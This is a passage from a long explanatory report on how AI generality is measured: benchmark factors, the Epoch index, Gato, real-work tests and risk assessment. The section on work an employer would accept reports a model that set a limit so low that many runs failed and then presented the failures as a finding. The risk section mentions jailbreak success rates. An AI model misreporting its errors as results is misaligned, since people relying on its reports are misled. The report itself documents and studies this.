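The paper shows profiles only for imaginary systems. The first falls below the human median on at least one faculty, so it would probably struggle with some real-world work. The second beats the median on all ten faculties, and the third matches the 99th percentile on all of them. Even the second profile would be hard for a person to match. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. The real proportion must be higher, because people who do well on one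 mental test tend to do well on others, but it would still be well under half.

Requiring a minimum score on every faculty is also a way of combining scores. It is the extreme case of Fourati's formula, in which only the weakest result counts. Each faculty still needs a single score from many tasks, which Burnell and colleagues suggest calculating by simple aggregation or with a statistical model. The framework therefore moves the averaging from across faculties to within each one, where it probably does less harm, because two memory tests have more in common than a memory test and a music test.

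The teams disagree more seriously about workarounds. A model that can't form lasting memories can reread a very long transcript each time or look up notes in a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality, because rereading takes a lot of computation and becomes unreliable once a task runs for days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues score what the whole system accomplishes, however it does it, so a good enough set of notes would count as memory. Burnell and colleagues' approach seems the better default for safety, because a system that keeps notes can carry out a long plan. But testers who use it should make the tasks long enough to find the point where the notes stop working.

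The software around a model can greatly affect its score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that kept OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. The AGI Society reports both figures, and it would be hard to single out either as the measure of GPT-6 Astra's ability.

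### Whether any test can cover everything

Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues made a more basic objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title comes from a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, but finds only an odd assortment of things under odd headings, with everything else outside the door. They argued that researchers had been treating benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language exercises, as if they were similarly complete. Each benchmark is a finite collection that particular people put together for specific purposes. It can show progress on its own exercises, but it can't represent vision or language in general, let alone intelligence.

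A varied suite of held-out tests partly addresses this. Developers can't train on questions they haven't seen, and a system that has only learned the quirks of one format should do worse when the format changes. The human baseline also helps, because it replaces an arbitrary pass mark with a comparison to human performance.

Even a complete profile across the ten abilities wouldn't answer the complaint about selection, because somebody chose those ten. An opinion poll can represent millions of voters with a thousand interviews, but only because the pollster has some idea of who the voters are and can sample from all of them. There is no complete list of cognitive tasks to sample from. Burnell and colleagues say that their list of abilities isn't definitive, that AI systems may have abilities people lack, and that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

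A few tests could be enough to measure a system's breadth if performance on one task reliably predicted performance on others. Psychologists have argued about that possibility since 1904.

### When scores rise and fall together

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. He suggested that a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, explained the pattern. Later studies found the same pattern in many populations, with one common factor typically accounting for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores.

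Principal component analysis is a standard way to look for such a pattern. Applied to AI models, it works like this:

1. Rescale every benchmark so that its scores vary by the same amount across models.
2. Find the weighted sum of benchmarks that spreads the models out as much as possible. This is the first principal component.
3. Divide its variance by the total variance of all the benchmarks, which gives its share.
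4. Find the next weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and repeat.

For two benchmarks with a positive correlation of r, the first component's share of the variation is (1 + r)/2. If r is 0.8, the share is 90%. If the benchmarks are uncorrelated, it is still 50%, because there are only two of them. With four uncorrelated benchmarks and many models, it would be about 25%. The share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many benchmarks were used.

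In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), a large study of this kind, Ilić and Gignac used factor analysis, a closely related method that first sets aside what is specific to each test. Across 591 models and 12 benchmarks, a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. The typical correlation between a benchmark and the factor was 0.81.

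Other teams have found similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for the first factor, though up to three components were larger than random data would produce. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a smaller, early study of 29 models that instead found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, although these were correlated.

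Suppose that scores on some benchmark vary between models with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the general factor explains 66% of the variance in those scores, knowing a model's position on that factor would cut the typical error in guessing its score from 20 points to about 12. That is a real improvement, but some guesses would still be far off.

The factor is also weaker evidence of breadth than its name suggests, because correlations describe a population of systems and a set of tests rather than any one system. If a hundred pocket calculators, some well made and some faulty, were tested on addition, subtraction and multiplication, the good ones would do well on all three tests and the faulty ones badly. A single factor would explain nearly all the variation in scores, but every calculator would still be narrow. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence" because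 their benchmarks mostly reflected acquired knowledge.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has turned the general factor into a running score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They needed a way to compare models that had never taken the same tests, since old benchmarks become too easy and developers stop reporting them. Their formula is:

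score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise on that benchmark as capability increases. σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with D_b = 2 and α_b = 2, they would score 31% and 79%.

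A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores. The original dataset covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two benchmarks can still be compared if some models were tested on both, much as players who compete in two leagues allow a comparison between the leagues.

The Epoch AI index now draws on 41 benchmarks. Its public version uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As of early August 2026, the highest score was 162, for Claude Fable 5.

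This index measures performance and assumes breadth. The formula gives each model a single capability number, which Ho and colleagues chose for simplicity while acknowledging that no single number can fully capture a model's capabilities. It predicts scores well on many benchmarks, but its errors reveal differences between models. Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and several fell short on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. An assessor therefore can't tell from a rise in the index whether a model has improved everywhere or mainly at coding.

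Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the index's single score leaves out. In the underlying data, the first principal component covers about half the variance and has positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second, which the title calls "Claudiness", is only just distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

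### Why the passage of time matters

Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age. Among ten-year-olds, the correlation is much weaker. Similarly, scores on different tasks are correlated across old and new language models because nearly every new model does better than nearly every old one at nearly everything.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for those in different categories, although the notes on method reverse those two figures. Epoch AI warns that a wide spread of model release dates raises such correlations. For example, GPT-2 from 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025 will rank in the same order on almost any test.

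*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tries to deal with this by splitting models into periods. It uses four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

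Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models became more specialised when some developers began training them for step-by-step reasoning. When he pooled the models from all periods, the share stayed above 90%, which fits the idea that progress over time was hiding differences between models from the same period.

The last row is weak evidence. With four models and four tests, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance even if the tests were unrelated. The data behind the drop from 92% to 80% are slightly better, but the drop may have another cause. By 2024 the leading models were close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, and when every model scores about 95%, the remaining differences are mostly noise. Krakauer describes this problem and calls his results provisional.

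He also removed the general component from a set of five benchmarks and found that the leftover correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He interprets this as a sign of specialised groups of abilities. But removing a component that weights five tests almost equally makes the leftovers sum to roughly zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, which is more interesting than the negative average.

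In what may be his simplest and most useful check, he estimated how much scores on each benchmark rise per year, subtracted that trend and repeated the analysis on 19 models. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release dates explain some of the pattern but not most of it. Models that are unusually good for their time at one thing tend to be unusually good at others.

### One ability or many

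Epoch AI offers a "deep" and a "contingent" explanation for the general component. In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent explanation, many separate abilities each need their own work, and they improve together because customers want models that do everything and developers pay for all of that work.

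Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation, but the two have different implications for untested abilities. If the deep explanation is right, a model's results in mathematics and programming are evidence about abilities that nobody has trained or tested, such as planning a laboratory procedure. If the contingent explanation is right, the results are evidence only about abilities that developers happened to be working on at the same time. A model with excellent scores might then be very bad at the untested task, or very good at it because a developer trained it for that task without disclosing it.

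Past systems offer evidence for both sides. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, but early large language models learned to predict text from fairly unsorted web pages and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be strange if general ability were enough. That evidence isn't conclusive either, since the specialised training might improve other skills.

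A mixture seems more likely than either extreme. Psychologists have never settled the same question about humans, and test scores can share a common factor without any single ability behind it. Krakauer cites a theory from 1916 in which tests correlate because each draws on a sample of many small mental processes and the samples overlap. For language models, the overlap could lie in the training text, which is similar across companies.

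Epoch AI suggests that the two explanations could be separated by finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general component. If they do, that supports the deep explanation. Using models released within a few months of one another would prevent a shared upward trend from producing the correlation. It is hard to know what counts as unusual, though, because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Publication is also biased, since a benchmark on which the best models do badly gets more attention than one on which they do as well as expected.

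Developers could run a cleaner experiment by giving a copy of a model extra training in a single skill, then testing both versions on a wide range of tasks left out of that training. Broad gains would suggest a shared ability, while gains only in the trained skill and closely related ones would suggest separate abilities. Repeating this with several different skills would also show which abilities improve together, and so which tests can substitute for others.

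## Where multi-task, multimodal models fit

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind network trained on 604 tasks. Gato could play Atari games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Researchers had often used one network design for many tasks, but they usually trained a separate copy for each. Gato used the same weights, the numbers a network learns in training, for every task.

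Today's assistants rest on the same basic idea, and people still disagree about whether to call them narrow, broad or general.

### One stream of tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words with a number for each, and learns to predict the next one. Reed and colleagues put everything else into the same format:

- *Text* became word fragments numbered from 0 to 31,999.
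- *Button presses* became whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- *Joint positions and motor forces* became values between −1 and 1, which then went into 1,024 equal bins numbered from 32,000 to 33,023. A reading of exactly zero lands in the middle, at about 32,512.
- *Images* became squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A small extra network turned each square into the same kind of internal signal that the numbered tokens produce.

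Gato had no hearing, but developers have since added sound in much the same way, by cutting recordings into short slices.

Training worked by lowering a single quantity, the loss:

loss = −Σ m(l) × log p(s_l | s₁, …, s_(l−1)), summed over every position l in the sequence

- s_l is the token at position l.
- p is the probability the network gave that token after seeing all the earlier ones.
- m(l) is 1 if the token is text or an action, and 0 if it is an image or another observation.

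A correct token adds 0.69 to the loss if the network assigned it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the network assigned it 1%. Because the mask m includes only text and action tokens in the loss, Gato was trained to predict what to write or do next, but not what it would observe.

The formula doesn't identify the task. Two Atari games can share the same buttons and picture format, so Gato needed a hint about which one it was playing. For games and robots, Reed and colleagues gave it the opening of a successful demonstration. A present-day assistant gets the hint from a written instruction, which is much easier to supply.

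On more than 450 tasks, Gato scored at least halfway between random play and the specialist agent it had learned from. It stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as well as a comparable single-task system. Its conversation was often superficial or wrong. It matched or beat the average person at 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size that Reed and colleagues trained only on Atari beat the average person at 44. Breadth therefore lowered Gato's performance somewhat, at least at 1.2 billion weights. They chose that size so that Gato could control a robot arm in real time.

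Results on transfer were mixed. Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data, then trained smaller versions of the network on some demonstrations of each. Earlier training on all the data helped most with swinging up a pole and with a simulated assembly job. Earlier training on only text and photographs didn't help with either, but it did help with foraging for apples in a 3D world, perhaps because the scenery there looks fairly natural. For Atari boxing, a network with no earlier training seemed to do better than the others. Skills carried over mainly when the new task resembled something in the training data, which fits the idea of many separate abilities better than the idea of a single one.

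Gato also needed fine-tuning to learn a new task, because its context window of 1,024 tokens was too short for it to learn from a demonstration alone. Its training data showed the robot stacking only red objects on blue ones. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the new task.

Later generalist models performed closer to the level of specialists. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a system for robot arms that, in simulation, came within 10% of single-task experts on every family of tasks except tower building. The experts had an advantage because they received exact data about the objects, while RoboCat had only camera images.

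A leading model of late 2026 can do a great deal of office work from a typed request, without fine-tuning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in web forms, updates customer records, organises calendars, analyses scientific data, builds websites and checks that they work. The model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November.

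### Narrow, broad, general or none of these

IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* classifies ChatGPT as narrow because it is "limited to the single task of text-based chat". This treats the medium as the task, though text chat can be used for many different tasks. The explainer is also out of date. It still lists Bard, which Google renamed in early 2024, and ChatGPT now handles images, speech and other software. Its only categories are narrow, general and super, so anything short of AGI has to count as narrow. Gil's 2017 slides had included a "broad" category between narrow and general.

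A better argument for "narrow" is that these models are trained on a single objective. Gato learned all 604 of its tasks by predicting the next token. But a single objective can require many abilities. Being able to do a proof, for example, helps a model predict the proof's last line. Developers also now follow next-token training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, so prediction is no longer the only objective.

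Goertzel makes the strongest version of this argument, building on his idea of a closed scope. People keep adding to the internet's record of human tasks, which now includes many that nobody knew how to do a hundred years ago. A system tied to that record would not add new ones.

Those who prefer a label like "broad" accept that these models handle a wide range of tasks but point to abilities they lack. Kriuk says that building ever larger models produces "broader narrow intelligence". He gives the models top marks for covering tasks, partial marks for adapting without human help, and almost none for changing their own structure. A large network stays a large network even when a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no questions, would suit the problem. An assistant's weights also normally stay fixed after release, so a year of work at a firm doesn't train it as it would train an employee.

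The other reason to call these models "broad" is that their skills are uneven, though the gaps in the top models' benchmark scores are now fairly small. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch AI's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. For comparison, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 20 points apart on the overall index.

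The unevenness is easier to see in longer tasks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, and judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. No public instructions existed, so the model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six games, all on the first try. He also asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major factual errors, but the first version was joyless and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed these problems within minutes once he complained, but it hadn't caught either one itself.

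The claim that AGI has already arrived, which Huang and Brockman made in September 2026, goes back at least to 2023. That year, a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck tested an early GPT-4 on mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, the team's paper, called the model an early and still incomplete version of an AGI. Goertzel noted that saying a system shows "sparks" of AGI is a weaker claim than calling it an AGI.

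Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig dropped the qualification a few months later in their essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that the leading models already handled a wide range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of data, and could take instructions. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians treat as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though every later computer has been better. The comparison works if the models' remaining faults are in performance, like ENIAC's slowness, but works less well if the models lack an ability, such as learning on the job.

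Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) also answer yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. They assume that people have general intelligence and that it comes in degrees, so a machine needn't do everything to qualify. Their evidence, which the aggregator Briefly quotes, includes a Turing test from March 2025 in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. They also cite mathematics medals, help with new theorems, and scientific hypotheses that later experiments confirmed.

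The Turing test result is probably the weakest item, because it shows how a judge perceives text conversations but says little about whether the model could do anyone's job. The rest is more impressive. Chen and colleagues also accuse sceptics of responding to every success by predicting that the machines will fail at something slightly harder. Some sceptics have done this, but the accusation doesn't apply to a critic who said in 2023 that the models don't go on learning after training and still says so now.

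Other writers think the question itself is badly put. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* comment, argues that human-level intelligence consists of many interrelated abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, go further and deny that intelligence comes from breadth. They argue that an intelligent system must create new concepts, reconcile conflicting ones by giving reasons, and keep an identity over time, which includes explaining why it changed its mind. They consider a model that lacks these abilities only a simulation of intelligence, however many tasks it covers.

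Wang and Ji call their conditions testable but don't supply a test, and the first condition could set very different standards. Their examples of new concepts range from Einstein's curved spacetime to a child realising that water keeps its volume when poured into a taller glass. Hardly anyone meets the standard of Einstein's example, but current models may already meet the child's. Consistency is easier to check, since a tester can give a model the same kind of work many times and count how often the result is good enough.

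### General models against purpose-built ones

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians, offers a nearly direct comparison. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's six problems. People first translated the problems into a formal language that a computer can check. The systems solved four, enough for a silver medal, but took up to three days on some of them. Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

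In 2025 a version of Google's general model Gemini and an experimental language model from OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

The comparison is imperfect because Google had given Gemini a collection of good solutions and extra training in mathematical reasoning, and the 2024 systems had also used language models for some of the work. Still, the general models scored higher in far less time, without the formal translation.

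By late 2026, general models were proving results that had defeated professionals. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI produced a proof about Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. The written version runs to 1,147 pages, and physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version.

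These proofs are a serious problem for the closed-scope argument because neither was on the internet for a model to copy. Goertzel could fairly reply that the internet has many good examples of theorem proving, even if these particular proofs were new. But by that standard, most human mathematicians would also be working within the same closed scope.

The evidence from biology is thinner. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that 35 of 322 laboratory-made proteins (about 11%) attached to their targets. Their shapes were designed by GPT-6.2, a general model that also writes spreadsheets. Without a test of a purpose-built design program on the same targets in the same laboratory, we can't tell which is better. But the result does show that a general model can produce useful work in a field where specialised software has had well-known successes.

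None of this reverses Gato's result on Atari, where a specialist network of the same size beat the general one. The general models of 2025 and 2026 were built with far more computing and money than any specialised mathematics system. A specialist of the same size and budget might still win at its own subject, but hardly anyone will build one as long as a general model can do the mathematics and also be sold for everything else.

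### Work an employer would accept

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks drawn from real work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used the standards Epoch AI applies to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task to the model.

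The best two models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A junior researcher might also set the limit too low, but a decent one would probably question why a fifth of the results were blank.

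In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score roughly the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

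"None on any task" understates what models can do. Epoch AI's October team dropped chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If testers drop tasks as models master them, models will always fail at most of the tasks that remain. The tasks also come from one small research organisation with a demanding house style.

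However, other tests of whole projects, drawn from different kinds of work, show similar results. The Remote Labor Index uses paid freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and measures how often human judges rate the AI's version at least as good as the professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. AA-Briefcase, described in The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, gives models multi-week office projects with thousands of scattered emails, chat messages and transcripts. Fable 5 also had the top score on this test, but it met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. Both results are for a model that Anthropic has since replaced more than once.

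How much these results weaken the claim that models are "already general" depends on which people the models are compared with. Few well-educated adults could design Epoch AI's graphics, plan its experiments and analyse a data centre to a professional standard, so the models look strong by that comparison. Morris and colleagues instead compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, and Epoch AI's test is close to that. Chen and colleagues could accept all of these results and still call the models general, because they treat generality as a matter of degree.

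This evidence counts most against calling these models "narrow". "Broad" seems the best fit for now, since they do many tasks in many domains but can't yet be trusted to finish most professional jobs unaided. Wang and Ji's doubts about depth look too strong given the proofs. The demand for consistency is still justified, because the same family of models can prove a theorem that nobody else could and then mistake a setting it chose for a discovery.

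### What counts as the system

All these verdicts describe a model together with the tools its developers have connected to it. IBM's description of ChatGPT was roughly accurate for a chat window with no tools attached. That version can explain how to update a customer record, but with a browser the same model can update the record itself and do anything else that someone with a web login could do.

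Running code extends a model more than browsing does, because the model can build what it lacks. Kriuk is right that a large network doesn't turn into a decision tree when a problem calls for one. But a network that can run code can write a program that trains a decision tree on the data, and then use the tree's answers. This changes the structure of the system without changing the network, and the person who asked for the analysis benefits as much as if the network itself had changed.

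A model whose weights no longer change can partly make up for this by saving files. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera. On each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice rounds in different scenes and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested in ten new scenes, starting each one with a copy of those files and no other memory of earlier rounds.

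GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Fable 5.2 in 43 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time without disturbing a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Gato learned robot control from thousands of recorded episodes and produced joint commands directly. These models instead used a programming environment and a folder of notes, which were enough for several tasks but not for handling soft cloth or slippery plates.

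We can't tell from the scores how much the notes contributed, since that would take a second run without them. The Remote Labor Index has a similar problem. The Center for AI Safety paired the newer models with better supporting software, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% combines improvements in both.

Whether a model seems able to learn to solve unfamiliar problems can depend on its supporting software. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, as saying that GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. That is good evidence that these models can learn after training. Yet the same model, with identical weights, scored far lower with the organisers' standard software, and someone who saw only that result could reasonably call it broad but weak at learning.

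## How breadth changes the steps of a risk assessment

Safety assessors normally start by writing down what a product is and what people will use it for, which is hard to do for a model whose abilities change with its supporting software. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) describes safety engineering as a loop in which engineers assess the risks, choose measures to reduce them, sometimes change the product, and then assess it again, even after it has gone on sale. The loop is much the same for narrow and general systems, but most of its steps depend on the initial description of the product and its uses.

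### A tumour detector

Take an imaginary program that looks for lung tumours in CT scans. A conventional assessment would go roughly like this (all the numbers are invented):

1. *State the intended purpose and operating conditions.* The program marks possible tumours on chest scans of adults from three models of scanner, and a radiologist also reads every scan. The maker doesn't offer it for children, for other organs or for use without a radiologist.
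2. *List the hazards.* The program may miss a tumour or mark healthy tissue. Radiologists may come to trust it too much, and an update to the scanner may change how the images look.
3. *Estimate likelihood and severity.* If a hospital scans 10,000 people a year and 1% have a tumour, a program that misses 5% of tumours will miss five. If the radiologist catches four of those, one patient a year gets a late diagnosis, and doctors have a fair idea of what a delay does to survival.
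4. *Test on representative cases.* The maker runs the program on past scans with known outcomes, from the kinds of patients and scanners it will meet in use.
5. *Monitor.* The hospital compares the program's marks with later diagnoses and watches for a change in the error rate.

The intended purpose determines nearly everything in this assessment, including which hazards to consider, which patients to include in the test and what counts as an error. The form of the output also makes the assessment easier, because the program can only put marks on images. Even if its network had learned to do something else, the program would have no way of doing it.

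Such an assessment can still go wrong, for example if the hospital buys a fourth model of scanner or starts using the program on teenagers. But those changes would depart from a written description, so somebody has a chance of noticing them.

### The same steps for an assistant

The intended purpose of a general-purpose assistant is something like "help people with work they can do on a computer", which rules out almost nothing. Someone will show it a CT scan with no radiologist present. Anthropic probably hadn't listed "turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console" as a use before Mollick asked Claude to do it. Developers publish lists of forbidden uses, but these don't define the permitted ones.

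Without a list of uses, assessors have no clear point at which to stop listing hazards. Gipiškis and colleagues think the main difficulty at this step is making sure that nobody overlooks a source of risk. They recommend using experienced specialists and checklists, and they provide a long checklist that ranges from training data to weapons and privacy, but warn that it isn't exhaustive. A checklist for the tumour detector could have gaps too, but its author could follow a scan from the machine to the patient and ask what might go wrong at each point.

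Likelihood is harder to estimate for an assistant because it depends on who the users are and what they want. The tumour detector's errors are accidents, since nobody submits scans to fool it, but some of an assistant's users try to get it to help with things it should refuse, using prompts known as jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, a big improvement on 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an average failure rate is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. This isn't a forecast, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI adds other safeguards on top of refusals.

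Someone must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which Gipiškis and colleagues call arguably the hardest step for general-purpose AI. In mature fields, an engineer can often look up an agreed limit in a technical standard. The hospital could also compare the tumour detector's performance with a second radiologist's. No agreed limit exists for an assistant that helps a million people with their tax returns and a few with fraud, and engineers have no special authority to weigh that benefit against the harm.

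Monitoring is also weaker for broad systems. A missed tumour usually shows up later in the patient's records, whereas someone who follows bad legal advice may never find out that it was bad, let alone tell the developer. Uses also change over time, so a test set drawn from last month's requests may not represent current use.

### What 3,000 clean cases prove

Suppose the tumour detector makes no serious error in 3,000 representative cases. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run of n cases is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

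(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 3,000, the assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

Even for a narrow product, it matters whether that rate covers all scans or only those with tumours. If 1% of the scans show a tumour, the test contains only 30 tumours, and finding all 30 shows only that the program misses fewer than about 10% of tumours. The imaginary detector, which misses 5%, would have about a one-in-five chance of finding all 30. Its maker should therefore add more scans with tumours, which is easy enough when everyone knows what the program is meant to detect.

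Now suppose an assistant has 1,000 kinds of use. To get the same bound on each, testers need 3,000 cases per use, or 3 million in all. If an expert takes five minutes to grade each answer, the grading alone will take about 140 working years. Another model could grade the answers faster, but somebody would then have to assess how well it grades.

Three million test cases, or 3,000 for each of 1,000 uses, wouldn't justify 95% confidence that every use has a failure rate below 0.1%. If every use had a true failure rate of 0.1%, about 50 of them would still get through their 3,000 cases without a failure, by luck. To be 95% confident about all the uses together, testers would need almost 10,000 cases per use, or about 10 million in total. They could use fewer if results on one use reliably predicted results on another, but researchers haven't settled whether they do.

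An option that requires less testing is to draw 3,000 requests at random from everything people ask. If none of them led to a failure, we could be about 95% confident that the overall failure rate was below 0.1%, but the sample would include few, if any, examples of rare uses. A use that makes up one in 10,000 requests has a 74% chance of not appearing in the sample at all. If each of the 700 million weekly users that Bengio and colleagues counted made one request a week, that use would come up 70,000 times a week.

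These figures hold only if the testers have a complete list of uses or a fair sample of them. Even many translation tests can't establish an upper limit on how often the assistant gets a drug dose wrong, and tests of current uses don't cover uses that people invent later.

### Undetected abilities

An assistant may also have abilities that its developer doesn't know about. To find them, testers have to use better prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. A failed test is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may be able to do the task when asked in a better way.

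OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available supporting software. The makers of the tumour detector don't need to do any of this, because hospitals will run the same version they tested.

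Developers have sometimes fallen short of this standard. In a change log for its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) records that some of its 2024 evaluations left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, or taking many answers and keeping the best. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had greatly underestimated the models. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like.

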